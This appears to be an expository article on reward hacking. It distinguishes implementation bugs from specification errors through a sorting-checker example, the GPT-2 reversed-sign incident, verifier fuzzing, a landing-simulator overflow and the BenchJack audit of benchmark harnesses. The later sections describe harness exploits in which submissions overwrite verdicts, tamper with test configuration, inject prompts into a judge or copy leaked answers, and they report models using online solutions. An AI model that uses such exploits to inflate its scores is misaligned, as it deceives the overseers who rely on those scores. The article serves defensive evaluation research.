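# Implementation bugs and specification errors in reward hacking

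## What a reward designer intends, writes down and runs

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training without accomplishing the task its designers intended. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Researchers often encounter reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues reported in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a group at the AI laboratory DeepMind had collected around 60 examples by April of that year. In one, a boat in a racing game went round in circles for bonus points instead of finishing the course.

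Two different mistakes can lead to reward hacking. In an implementation bug, the program that computes the reward contains a coding error and returns values its author didn't intend. In a specification error, the program correctly implements a rule that rewards something nobody wanted. A programmer can fix a coding error by comparing the code with the rule, but this comparison can't reveal a specification error because the code matches the rule.

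In reinforcement learning, an agent's *policy* gives the probability of each available action in every situation. The *reward function* assigns a number to what the agent does. The *return* of one run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. Training searches through policies and tends to move towards higher J, though it may not reach the best policy. The J it raises is always that of the software actually running, even if that software doesn't do what its designer intended.

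### Three rewards for one task

The *intended reward* is the ranking of behaviours that the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *designed reward* is the rule the designer decided on and would give if asked what the code is meant to compute. The *implemented reward* is the number the running software returns. An *implementation bug* is a difference between the implemented and the designed reward. A *specification error* is a difference between the designed and the intended reward that causes unwanted behaviour to be rewarded. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns high implemented reward and low intended reward, and either kind of error can make one possible.

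Suppose a team wants to train a language model to write sorting programs. A *verifier*, meaning a program that checks an answer and returns the reward, feeds each submitted program a list such as [3, 1, 2] and examines what comes back. The team wants the same numbers in ascending order. The designer settles on a shorter rule, "the output is in ascending order", and a programmer turns it into Python:

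```
def reward(output):
    for i in range(len(output) - 2):
        if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
            return 0
    return 1
```

The 2 in the second line is an implementation bug and should be a 1. It makes the loop stop a step early, so the code never compares the last two numbers. If a submission returns [1, 3, 2], the code compares only 1 with 3, which are in order, and returns full reward. The designer would say at once that this output should earn nothing.

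Once the loop is corrected, [1, 3, 2] fails, as it should, but a submission that ignores its input and returns the empty list still passes. An empty list has no pair out of order, so it satisfies the designer's rule. The rule omits the requirement that the output contain the input's numbers. This is a specification error, and proofreading the code against the rule will not reveal it.

A submission can also pass without relying on either the bad loop or the short rule. The verifier sits inside a *test harness*, the software that runs the submission, collects the results and reports the score. If a submission can write to where the harness stores the verdict, it can return [3, 2, 1] and still be recorded as a pass. The checking function implements the designer's rule correctly, but the reward that reaches training differs from the one the rule gives, so a harness flaw like this is still a departure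 from the designed reward.

### Building the product right and building the right product

Software engineers drew much the same distinction decades ago. Verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking that the specification and the finished program serve the user's need. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* summarizes verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" It credits both questions to the software engineer Barry Boehm, citing his *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), though lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College say only that they are "apparently" his. Boehm had already published a conference paper on the same subject, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*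 (1979).

For the sorting checker, verification means comparing the loop with the phrase "in ascending order", which catches the skipped pair. Validation means asking whether ascending order is all that people want from a sorting program. Anyone who asks this will soon think of a program that returns an empty list, which is in ascending order but has none of the input's items.

Boehm argued in *Software Engineering* (1979) that validation is part of an engineer's job. Writing a correct program for an arbitrary specification is not enough, because the product also has to be useful. He described an order-processing project that did "a beautiful job" of structured programming but put too little work into defining what the system was for. The resulting system was more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced.

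Using data from IBM and his own company, TRW, Boehm reported in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983) that mistakes in requirements and design outnumber coding mistakes on large projects. In one command-and-control system, 19 of 20 types of indexing error, the family that includes the skipped last pair, arose in coding and one in design, while ten of 12 types of user-interface error arose in design. These proportions may well not hold for reward functions, which are usually far smaller programs, and Boehm's design errors include mismatches between a program and its database that have little to do with choosing a wrong goal. Still, the counts are a reason to expect that a review aimed at one kind of mistake will miss many of the other kind.

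AI safety researchers have adopted the engineers' scheme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides part of its agenda into specifying the properties an AI system should have, validating that those properties are desirable, designing and implementing the system, and verifying that it meets the specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reward hacking under specifying and validating. The empty list example belongs there, but the skipped pair example fits badly because its specification was correct and the failure was one of verification.

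It was not quite a failure of verification in the Consensus's sense, either, because that sense refers to testing the AI system. Here the reward code needed testing, and somebody could have done that before any training began. The word "verifier" is also confusing, because a verifier checks the submission but may not have been tested itself.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

A three-part scheme from DeepMind resembles the three rewards, but its third part is behaviour rather than a reward. Analytics India Magazine glosses the ideal specification as the "wishes", the design specification as the "blueprint" and the revealed specification as the "behaviour". *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) attributes these three terms to a 2018 piece by Ortega and Maini.

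*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the scheme with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants: the mug moved to its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot does once deployed.

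The ideal specification matches the intended reward well enough, but the design specification has no clear counterpart. The word "blueprint" suggests the designed reward, a plan that a programmer has yet to carry out. However, *Alignment of Language Agents* describes the design specification as what the designer "actually implements", and Rudner and Toner describe it as the specification "actually incorporated into the system". Those phrases suggest the running code. Suppose the designer of the mug robot decides on a penalty for lateness and the programmer gets the sign wrong, so that the robot earns extra reward for dawdling. The formula with the penalty and the code with the bonus both have some claim to be the design specification, so the bug, which is the difference between them, has no clear place in the scheme.

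The revealed specification describes behaviour rather than a reward, and behaviour can go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the reward. DeepMind (2022) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong thing. This can happen "even when the AI system is trained with a correct specification". In a simpler case, a model may not have learnt to sort yet. If it returns a jumbled list and a correct checker gives it zero, the revealed specification is far from the ideal one even though none of the three rewards contains an error.

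A gap between what designers wanted and what they observe is a reason to inspect the reward, but it does not show that the reward is faulty. The same caution applies when a deployed language model cheats on a task that a user set in a prompt. People also call this reward hacking, although the model may not be receiving any reward at that moment, and a faulty reward in training may or may not have caused the behavior.

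### Definitions with no middle term

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their main example is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

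If the designers had decided that the block must also stay upright, and a programmer had left that condition out of the code, the arm would have flipped the block in the same way. The definition would fit equally well, provided "literal specification" means the code that ran. It more or less has to mean that, because the code was the only specification the arm ever had to satisfy.

Krakovna and colleagues deliberately keep the category broad. They count the training environment and auxiliary rewards as part of the task specification, so they include a simulated walker that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem was the designer's false assumption about the simulator's physics rather than the bug. They also include reward tampering, in which an agent alters the reward signal or the stored objective itself, and the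 submission that overwrites its own verdict would fall under this. This grouping is sensible for someone worried that capable agents will find any flaw that exists, but it doesn't separate faults in the code from faults in the rule, which someone deciding which one to change needs to know.

The standard formal definition has the same two-ended shape. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a "true" reward with a "proxy" that training optimises. Write J₁ for a policy's value under one of them and J₂ for its value under the other. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

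J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

The sorting checker shows what the inequality leaves out. Suppose each list consists of at least three different numbers, and the intended reward is the fraction of lists that a submitted program actually sorts. One model always submits an honest but imperfect program, which sorts nine lists in ten and returns the rest in descending order. Three other models each submit a program that exploits one of the flaws.

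| Submitted program | Flaw it uses | Intended | Designed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts nine lists in ten, reverses the rest | None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sorts, then swaps the last two numbers | Loop skips the last pair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns the empty list | Rule omits the input's numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses the list and overwrites the verdict | Harness leaves the verdict open | 0 | 0 | 1 |

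Switching from the honest program to any of the other three raises the implemented reward from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the intended reward from 0.9 to 0, so the rewards are hackable in all three cases. Only the designed reward distinguishes the empty list from the other two. Telling the bad loop from the open harness requires finding where the software departs from the rule. The checker with the bad loop also accepts the empty list, so it makes more sense to ask which gap an exploit used than which kind of flaw a checker has.

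Skalse and colleagues explicitly include tampering in their framework. They call an earlier distinction between tampering with a reward and gaming it "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if its effects show up in the state of the environment. Experiments, too, often distinguish only between the intended behaviour and the reward the agent receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) pairs the reward the agent sees with a hidden performance function that represents the intended behaviour, with no separate record of a designed rule.

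The condition for hackability is also very easy to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical and notes how strict its standard of safety is. The standard is strict because J(π) is linear in the policy's visit counts, which are the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each situation. J(π) is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that situation and action. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change of policy increases J under one and decreases it under the other. A set of policies with even a little room to move in every direction will contain such a change.

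Skalse and colleagues proved that on sets of that kind, which include the set of all policies that may randomise, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Finite sets allow other unhackable pairs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of their result for finite sets, in which every reward has some unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor indifferent between all policies, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A finding of hackability means that some switch between policies would raise one reward while lowering the other, but not that training will lead to that switch. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave the case of limited optimisation to later work.

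The paper's cleaning robot example shows what is lost when the designed reward is left out. The robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, so it has eight possible plans. The true reward is one point per room, or [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen, is unhackable on those eight plans. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The vector [1, 0, 0] doesn't show whether the designer forgot two rooms or a loop in the code ended two steps early.

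One omission could be a specification error and the other an implementation bug. Suppose the designer forgets the kitchen and decides on [1, 1, 0], and a programmer's loop then drops the bedroom and leaves [1, 0, 0]. The designer's omission is harmless on these plans. The programmer's is also harmless when measured against the designed reward, because no plan that scores higher than another under [1, 0, 0] scores lower than it under [1, 1, 0]. With both omissions, however, the robot earns more by cleaning the one remaining room than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues point out that unhackability is not transitive, so a team that checks each gap separately and finds no exploit in either can still end up with a reward that can be exploited.

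To tell whether an exploit comes from an implementation bug or a specification error, someone has to recover the designed reward from a comment above the function, a formula in a paper, a test that records the expected score, or the designer's account. These records often lack detail, and some exploits are hard to classify even when the record is complete.

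## Errors in the reward computation

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case of a faulty reward. A team at the AI company OpenAI trained a language model on a reward built from human judgements. The paper gives the formula for the designed reward, but a bug in one version of the team's code reversed part of that reward.

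### A reversed sign

The team started from GPT-2, a model trained on web pages to continue text. In one task they wanted it to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes an excerpt x and a continuation y and returns a score r(x, y), which is higher for continuations that labellers would prefer.

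The score alone makes a poor target. When the team trained a model on an automatic sentiment score with nothing else in the formula, it responded to quite different prompts with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The sentiment scorer rated this sort of output 99.97% positive. The designed reward therefore subtracts a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

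Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to the continuation, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the trained model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree, and it grows as the trained model favours text that the original would rarely write. The original mostly writes fluent English, so the penalty keeps the trained model fluent too. Researchers still use the penalty, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists preserving fluency and mitigating reward hacking among the usual reasons.

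A refactor, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish, but this bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The trained model wrote natural language with the most negative content it could produce.

That description is slightly confusing, because if the score and the penalty had each changed sign once, the model would have earned reward for drifting away from normal English. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by two writers who go by Jai and Writer, gives an explanation that fits the outcome, in which the bug reversed the penalty and then reversed the whole reward, including the penalty. The penalty changed sign twice and ended up correct, while the score changed sign once: −(r + β KL) = −r − β KL.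 The script acknowledges that OpenAI never revealed the exact details, so this is a reconstruction.

There are four possible combinations of signs:

| Average reward | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|
| r − β KL (as designed) | Fluent text that labellers like |
| −r − β KL (as the outcome implies) | Fluent text that labellers dislike most |
| r + β KL | Gibberish, with some preference for a high score |
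| −r + β KL | Gibberish, with some preference for a low score |

Ziegler and colleagues give the best policy for the designed reward as π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β}, which multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the score. Reversing the sign of the score changes that factor to e^{−r/β}. Suppose the original model writes a sexually explicit continuation once in a hundred times, the score for it is −3, every other continuation scores 0, and β is 0.25. Under the designed reward, explicit text falls to about six in a hundred million. With the sign reversed, its weight becomes 0.01 × e¹², or about 1,628, against 0.99 for everything else, so it makes up 99.9% of the output.

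With a plus sign on the KL term, the formula no longer applies. For a given prompt, the best policy then always writes the continuation that maximizes r + β log(1/ρ), or −r + β log(1/ρ) if the score is reversed too. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For a random string of that length, log(1/ρ) averages at least 260. The team scaled the score to have a variance of 1 on the original model's text, so unless β is tiny, a string's improbability affects the total far more than labellers' opinion of it.

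The worst-rated fluent text was sexually explicit because the team had instructed labellers to rate such content very low. The model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The KL penalty probably did little to prevent this. In their sentiment experiments, the team adjusted β to hold the KL at about 10. A model that writes only one kind of text, but otherwise keeps the original's proportions, has a KL of log(1/p), where p is how often the original writes that kind of text. At a KL of 10, the model can therefore switch entirely to any kind of text that the original writes at least once in about 22,000 tries. If the faulty run had a similar setting, the penalty would easily have allowed explicit text while still ruling out random strings.

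Explicit text was an exploit because it earned high implemented reward and low intended reward. The implemented reward ranked equally fluent texts in the opposite order from the designed one, so ordinary progress in training led directly to the worst of them. This differs from a loophole, which is a flaw that training has to come across in a reward that is otherwise roughly right. Fixing the error didn't require reconsidering what makes a good continuation. The same project's summarisers learnt to copy whole sentences because labellers favoured copies, and correcting a sign would not have solved that problem.

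OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that the researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. It suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could have halted the training. The labellers' ratings alone could not correct the model. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* points out that lower ratings taught the reward model more precisely what people disliked, and the reversed sign meant that the language model was rewarded for producing it. Computing the reward for one cheerful and one miserable sentence before training began would have been a much simpler safeguard.

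### Cases that a verifier never checks

Most coding errors in a verifier, like the loop that skipped the last pair of numbers, affect only some answers, so a test with two ordinary examples can easily miss them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looked for such errors by fuzzing verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. In fuzzing, one program generates many deliberately awkward inputs for another and records which ones the other handles wrongly. Here the inputs were completions, which are answers a language model might give.

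Ray wrote two versions of each verifier, a buggy one with typical mistakes and a strict one that fixes them. Both checked the same completions. A completion that only the buggy version accepts points to a specific check that the buggy version lacks. The strict version also serves as a designed reward.

The maths verifiers grade simple arithmetic. The buggy version accepts an answer if the first number in the text is correct. If the right answer is 12, it gives full reward to "There are 12 months in a year, so the final answer is 15." It also accepts answers without a final-answer marker, ignores contradictions between two final answers, and has a numerical tolerance wide enough to accept nearby wrong values.

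The tool-call verifiers check JSON, a text format of named fields that a model can use to give instructions to other software, such as a calendar. The buggy version only checks that the required fields are present, so a request to schedule a meeting passes even if it has the wrong date or names the wrong tool. It also passes if it has extra fields, repeats a field, or surrounds the JSON with other text.

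The code verifiers grade short Python functions, such as ones that add numbers or reverse a string. The buggy version runs only the tests visible to the submission, so a function that hard-codes those answers passes. It also accepts a program that prints the expected text instead of returning the right value, and it does not properly time out endless loops. Submissions that tamper with the test run exploit a different weakness.

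Ray measured the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect completions that a verifier accepts. Over ten runs with different random samples, the average was 0.832 for the buggy maths verifier, 0.869 for the tool-call verifier and 0.557 for the code verifier. The strict versions accepted no incorrect completions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that this rate depends on what the designer counts as correct. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. Ray's maths cases include completions with wrong reasoning and a correct final answer, which a verifier that checks only final answers cannot reject.

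The strict verifiers' perfect record is weaker evidence for tool calls and code, because those two sets contained only incorrect completions. A verifier that rejected everything would have done equally well. The maths set had 80 correct and 120 incorrect completions in each run. About 100 of the 200 passed the buggy verifier and failed the strict one. The buggy verifier had roughly the same number of false positives, so the strict one seems to have rejected few, if any, of the correct answers that the buggy one accepted.

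Ray then repaired the buggy verifiers one check at a time and counted the incorrect completions that still passed:

| Verifier | Incorrect completions | Still accepted after each successive repair |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | Buggy 100; final-answer marker 28; contradictions 28; tight tolerance 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | Buggy 437; tool name 374; field values 187; extra fields 124; duplicate fields 62; exact JSON only 0 |
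| Code | 100 | Buggy 55; no credit for printed text 26; hidden tests 0; function name 0; time limit 0 |

Requiring a marker removed 72 of the 100 false positives in maths, while checking for contradictions afterwards removed none. The order of repairs affects these counts, so the zero doesn't show that the contradiction check is useless. The marker requirement may have already removed the false positives that the check would have caught. The zeros for function names and time limits in the code row may have the same explanation.

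The tool-call row also shows where the high rates come from. Ray lists eight ways to corrupt a tool call, and 500 completions divided evenly among them would give about 62 of each. Each repair removes 62 or 63 false positives, except the check on field values, which removes three times as many. The buggy verifier therefore apparently accepted about seven of the eight kinds of mistake. Its rate of 0.869 reflects how many kinds of mistake it accepts, not how often a trained model would make them.

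### How repeated reward finds a false positive

Training can teach a model to exploit a bug in the verifier without the model reading the verifier's code or knowing the bug exists. The model produces several answers, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. If an incorrect answer passes, it becomes more likely just as a correct one would. The model then produces it more often in the next round, so it is rewarded more often and becomes more likely again.

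A small model of training shows how this can crowd out correct answers. Suppose a policy chooses among a fixed list of answers, and chooses answer i with probability pᵢ = e^{θᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{θⱼ}, where training adjusts the numbers θ. If answer i earns reward Rᵢ, the average reward is J = Σ pᵢRᵢ, and its slope with respect to θᵢ is

∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − J).

The slope depends on how often the policy gives the answer and on how the answer's reward compares with the average, but not directly on whether the answer is correct.

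Suppose a policy initially gives a wrong answer that the verifier rejects with probability 85%, a wrong answer that it accepts with probability 10%, and the correct answer with probability 5%. The average reward is 0.15. The slopes are −0.1275 for the rejected answer, 0.085 for the false positive and 0.0425 for the correct answer. Both rewarded answers become more common at first, but the false positive gains twice as fast, and its lead keeps widening. If training follows these slopes exactly, the false positive eventually has practically all the probability. If the correct answer had started out more common than the false positive, it would have ended up with practically all the probability instead. False positives are therefore most dangerous on hard problems, where correct answers start out rare.

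Training can reinforce an answer only if the policy gives it, but the policy gives many answers during training. Ziegler and colleagues used two million continuations in a run. At that scale, a false positive that appears once in 100,000 attempts should appear about 20 times, even if its probability never rose.

Ray tested the effect with two simple optimisers. One scores a collection of answer templates, keeps the best and varies them. The other is close to the model above, with one adjustable number for each template. The second optimiser reached an average reward of 0.972 from the buggy maths verifier, but the strict verifier accepted only 16.9% of its final answers. For tool calls, the corresponding figures were 1.000 and 17.8%. The first optimiser gave similar results.

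When the strict verifiers supplied the reward instead, reward and correctness were necessarily equal in every experiment, because Ray used the strict verifier's verdict as the measure of correctness. With the strict reward, the second optimiser's answers were correct 90.6% of the time in maths and 91.6% in tool calls, compared with 16.9% and 17.8% with the buggy reward. The optimisers could find correct answers, but the buggy reward did not steer them towards those answers.

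A search using only the buggy verifier's rewards also found exploits in very few attempts. In 100 separate trials for each task, it found one within two queries 94 times in maths and 98 times in tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. These numbers mostly reflect how many of the templates in the pool were exploits. If three-quarters of a pool were exploits, two random draws would find one about 94% of the time. A language model's answers to a real problem could contain far fewer exploits.

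The study shows that reward feedback amplifies false positives once they are available, but not how often this happens in practice. Ray planted the bugs, the tasks are tiny, and neither optimiser is a neural network, let alone a large language model. The strict verifier also only approximates correctness. Its rate of zero applies to the completions that Ray generated, and it might accept some other completion that is incorrect.

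### A replay on existing software

To see whether software in use has similar weaknesses, Ray ran some of the completions through verifiers that other people had written. One of these, the open-source math answer checker math-verify, accepted all 40 correct completions and 10 of the 60 incorrect ones, a false-positive rate of 0.167. All ten false positives were of one type, in which the right value appears somewhere in the prose but the completion never presents it as the final answer.

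This is probably not a bug in math-verify. Ray calls it a mismatch with the study's stricter rule, which requires answers to carry a marker. If math-verify's developers meant it to accept unmarked answers, the code works as designed. But a team that trains with the checker and expects it to require a marker still has an implementation bug in its reward, because the software can compute a different reward from the one the team's rule specifies. The team can introduce this bug without writing any faulty code, by not checking what the borrowed code accepts.

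A second checker, built on the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, accepted all 40 correct completions and none of the 60 incorrect ones, whereas math-verify accepted the same 40 plus ten false positives. Ray presents this as a trade-off, because the SymPy checker accepted fewer completions in total and could parse only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for math-verify. However, it rejected no correct answers in this sample, and would do so only if they were in formats it can't parse.

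In the third test, the validator jsonschema, which checks whether JSON has the required structure, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls. But it had failed to parse any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero doesn't show whether it would catch a wrong date in a well-formed call. Ray recommends reporting a verifier's false positives together with how many completions it accepts and how many it can parse.

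### An overflow in a landing simulator

The arithmetic that produces a reward can also fail on values nobody expected. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control the brakes for landing aircraft. The aircraft catches a cable, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums that the cable unwinds from. Feldt's method, genetic programming, starts with random programs, scores each one and breeds the next generation from the best. The score, called fitness, serves as the reward.

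*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts co-authored by Feldt, describes the result. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force on the aircraft became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number was sometimes zero. A force of zero meant no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score.

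The account is somewhat unclear about which type of number was involved. Its heading refers to floating-point overflow, but its text says that numbers too large to store "roll-over" to zero. Standard floating-point arithmetic turns a number that is too large into infinity, whereas fixed-size whole numbers do roll over. For example, a counter that can hold values up to 65,535 returns to 0 when 1 is added to that maximum.

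The fault was in how the physics simulator calculated the force when the aircraft's hook caught the cable. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, explains how values from the simulator become a score. Programs receive penalties if the aircraft runs past 335 metres, the force in the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, the pilot experiences more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, or the force on the hook exceeds what the aircraft can withstand. A perfect program has a total penalty of zero. Such a scoring function can be correct and still reward a disastrous landing if the simulator passes it a force of zero.

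These rules seem to conflict with the story, because an aircraft with no force acting on it would not have slowed down and would have been penalised for running past the limit. Perhaps the zero affected the forces used in the score but not the aircraft's motion, or perhaps the version Feldt used in 1997 had different penalties. Either way, the implemented reward didn't penalise excessive force as designed, so this was an implementation bug, even though the faulty line was outside the scoring function.

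Testing the simulator with sensible braking programs would probably not have exposed the overflow, since such programs never produce forces that large. Random programs can, and selection multiplies any that benefit. In the experiments Feldt published, each run bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations and scored them on 25 landings apiece, for up to five million simulated landings. The bug was noticed because the scores were too good for such a hard problem. When no bug was found in the evolutionary algorithm, the simulator was suspected.

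Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, warns that the environment used to score programs must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure". Feldt tested the finished programs in 10,000 further landings, but the same simulator calculated the forces, so these tests would not have exposed an error in its force calculation. To find such an error, he would have needed an independent calculation of the force, just as Ray's strict verifiers provided a separate check on the buggy ones.

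## Test harnesses that let a submission set its own score

In Feldt's landing simulator, an overflow accidentally passed a false force to a sound scoring function. An AI agent can cause the same kind of failure itself. Such an agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Its submission often runs on the same machine as the software that grades it.

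A score depends on the condition the designer wants to check, the evidence the check reads, and the process that runs the check and reports the result. If the submission controls the evidence or the process, the score can be wrong even when the condition is correct.

### A correct condition with false evidence

Suppose the sorting team has repaired both flaws in its checker, which now requires the output to be in ascending order and contain exactly the input's numbers. The harness gives the submitted function the list [3, 1, 2] and compares the list it returns with the input list. In Python, the function receives the harness's own list, not a copy, so a submission can delete every number from that list and return an empty one. The harness then compares two empty lists, finds the same numbers in ascending order, and records a pass.

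The two lists that the harness compared do satisfy the condition, but the submission had changed the input list before the comparison. Keeping a private copy of the input would fix this without changing the definition of sorting. A submission could also leave the lists alone and instead replace the comparison function with one that always returns true, or overwrite the stored verdict.

Each false pass comes from an implementation bug in the code around the check, so proofreading the check itself won't reveal it. An incomplete or overly strict test suite is a different problem, because the condition it checks is wrong.

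*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a submission can also set its own score in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and runs each project's tests on the submitted repair. The tests run in the same container, an isolated software environment, that holds the agent's changes. The harness first restores a known set of test files, but it leaves any new files from the agent in place. The testing tool automatically loads one kind of configuration file, which can change the result reported for each test. With nine lines in such a file, a submission passes almost every task without repairing anything, however good the tests are.

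### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues reviewed known cases of reward hacking, sorted the flaws behind them into eight classes, and built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for such flaws in a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions, noting each point where data under the agent's control reaches the grader. It then checks for each class of flaw and lists the flaws it finds and the tasks they affect. Finally, it writes an exploit designed to get the highest score without solving any task.

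The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use an ordinary agent setup, and rely only on information and actions available to a model in a real run. It may not alter the benchmark beforehand.

Six of the eight classes are faults of isolation or trust, and two are faults in the checking logic:

| Flaw class | Kind of fault | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Isolation and trust | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the container that holds the agent's files |
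| Answers shipped with the test | Isolation and trust | NetArena's public code repository contains all 5,000 answers for one of its applications |
| Remote code execution | Isolation and trust | AgentBench's database grader can run part of an agent's answer as code |
| Prompt injection | Isolation and trust | WebArena pastes the agent's answer into a judge model's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends |
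| Trusting untrusted output | Isolation and trust | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | Isolation and trust | AgentBench's database container has administrator rights and can control other containers on the host |
| Weak string matching | Checking logic | WebArena accepts some answers that merely contain the right word, so one long list of likely answers passes many tasks |
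| Evaluation logic gaps | Checking logic | MLE-Bench returns no score when its grader crashes, and later code doesn't count a missing score as a failure |

The classes overlap. The SWE-bench exploit, for instance, needs both a shared container and a harness that believes the report coming out of it.

Leaked answers differ from the other isolation faults because the process runs as intended and the evidence is authentic. A copied answer does match the reference answer, but the match no longer shows that the agent did the work. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history. Agents can also find answers on the open web. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests on 40 security tasks from the benchmark Cybench, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used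 an online solution three times and its o3 did so once. Reviewers found no such case among nine other models.

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks in the audit, which together contain more than 8,600 tasks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main flaws behind the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Isolation failure, untrusted output |
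| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Isolation failure, untrusted output |
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning | 75 | Leaked answers, logic gap |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Isolation failure |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Untrusted output |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 | Leaked answers, weak matching |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | Code execution |
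| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Code execution |

The exploit reached a near-perfect score on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to cover. There, the exploit passed every task in the database part but scored below 90% overall.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, concentrated in four classes: leaked answers, code execution, logic gaps and untrusted output. Although logic gaps are common, flawed checking logic contributed to only two of the ten exploits, on MLE-Bench and WebArena, and both of those benchmarks also leaked answers. No benchmark was exploited through a logic flaw alone. Logic gaps contributed to few exploits mostly because an agent usually has to exploit them task by task, whereas a shared container exposes every task at once.

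BenchJack confirmed ten exploits by running them, but a coding agent reported the 219 flaws after reading the benchmarks' code, and the agent's instructions label them as not yet verified. For benchmarks that are expensive to run, the instructions also allow the agent to try an exploit on only a sample of tasks. Wang and colleagues mention a WebArena exploit in which a stand-in model answers as both the agent and the judge. An agent under test wouldn't normally judge itself, so that exploit is weak evidence about real runs, although WebArena's leaked answers and weak matching remain problems.

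### What a code search can find

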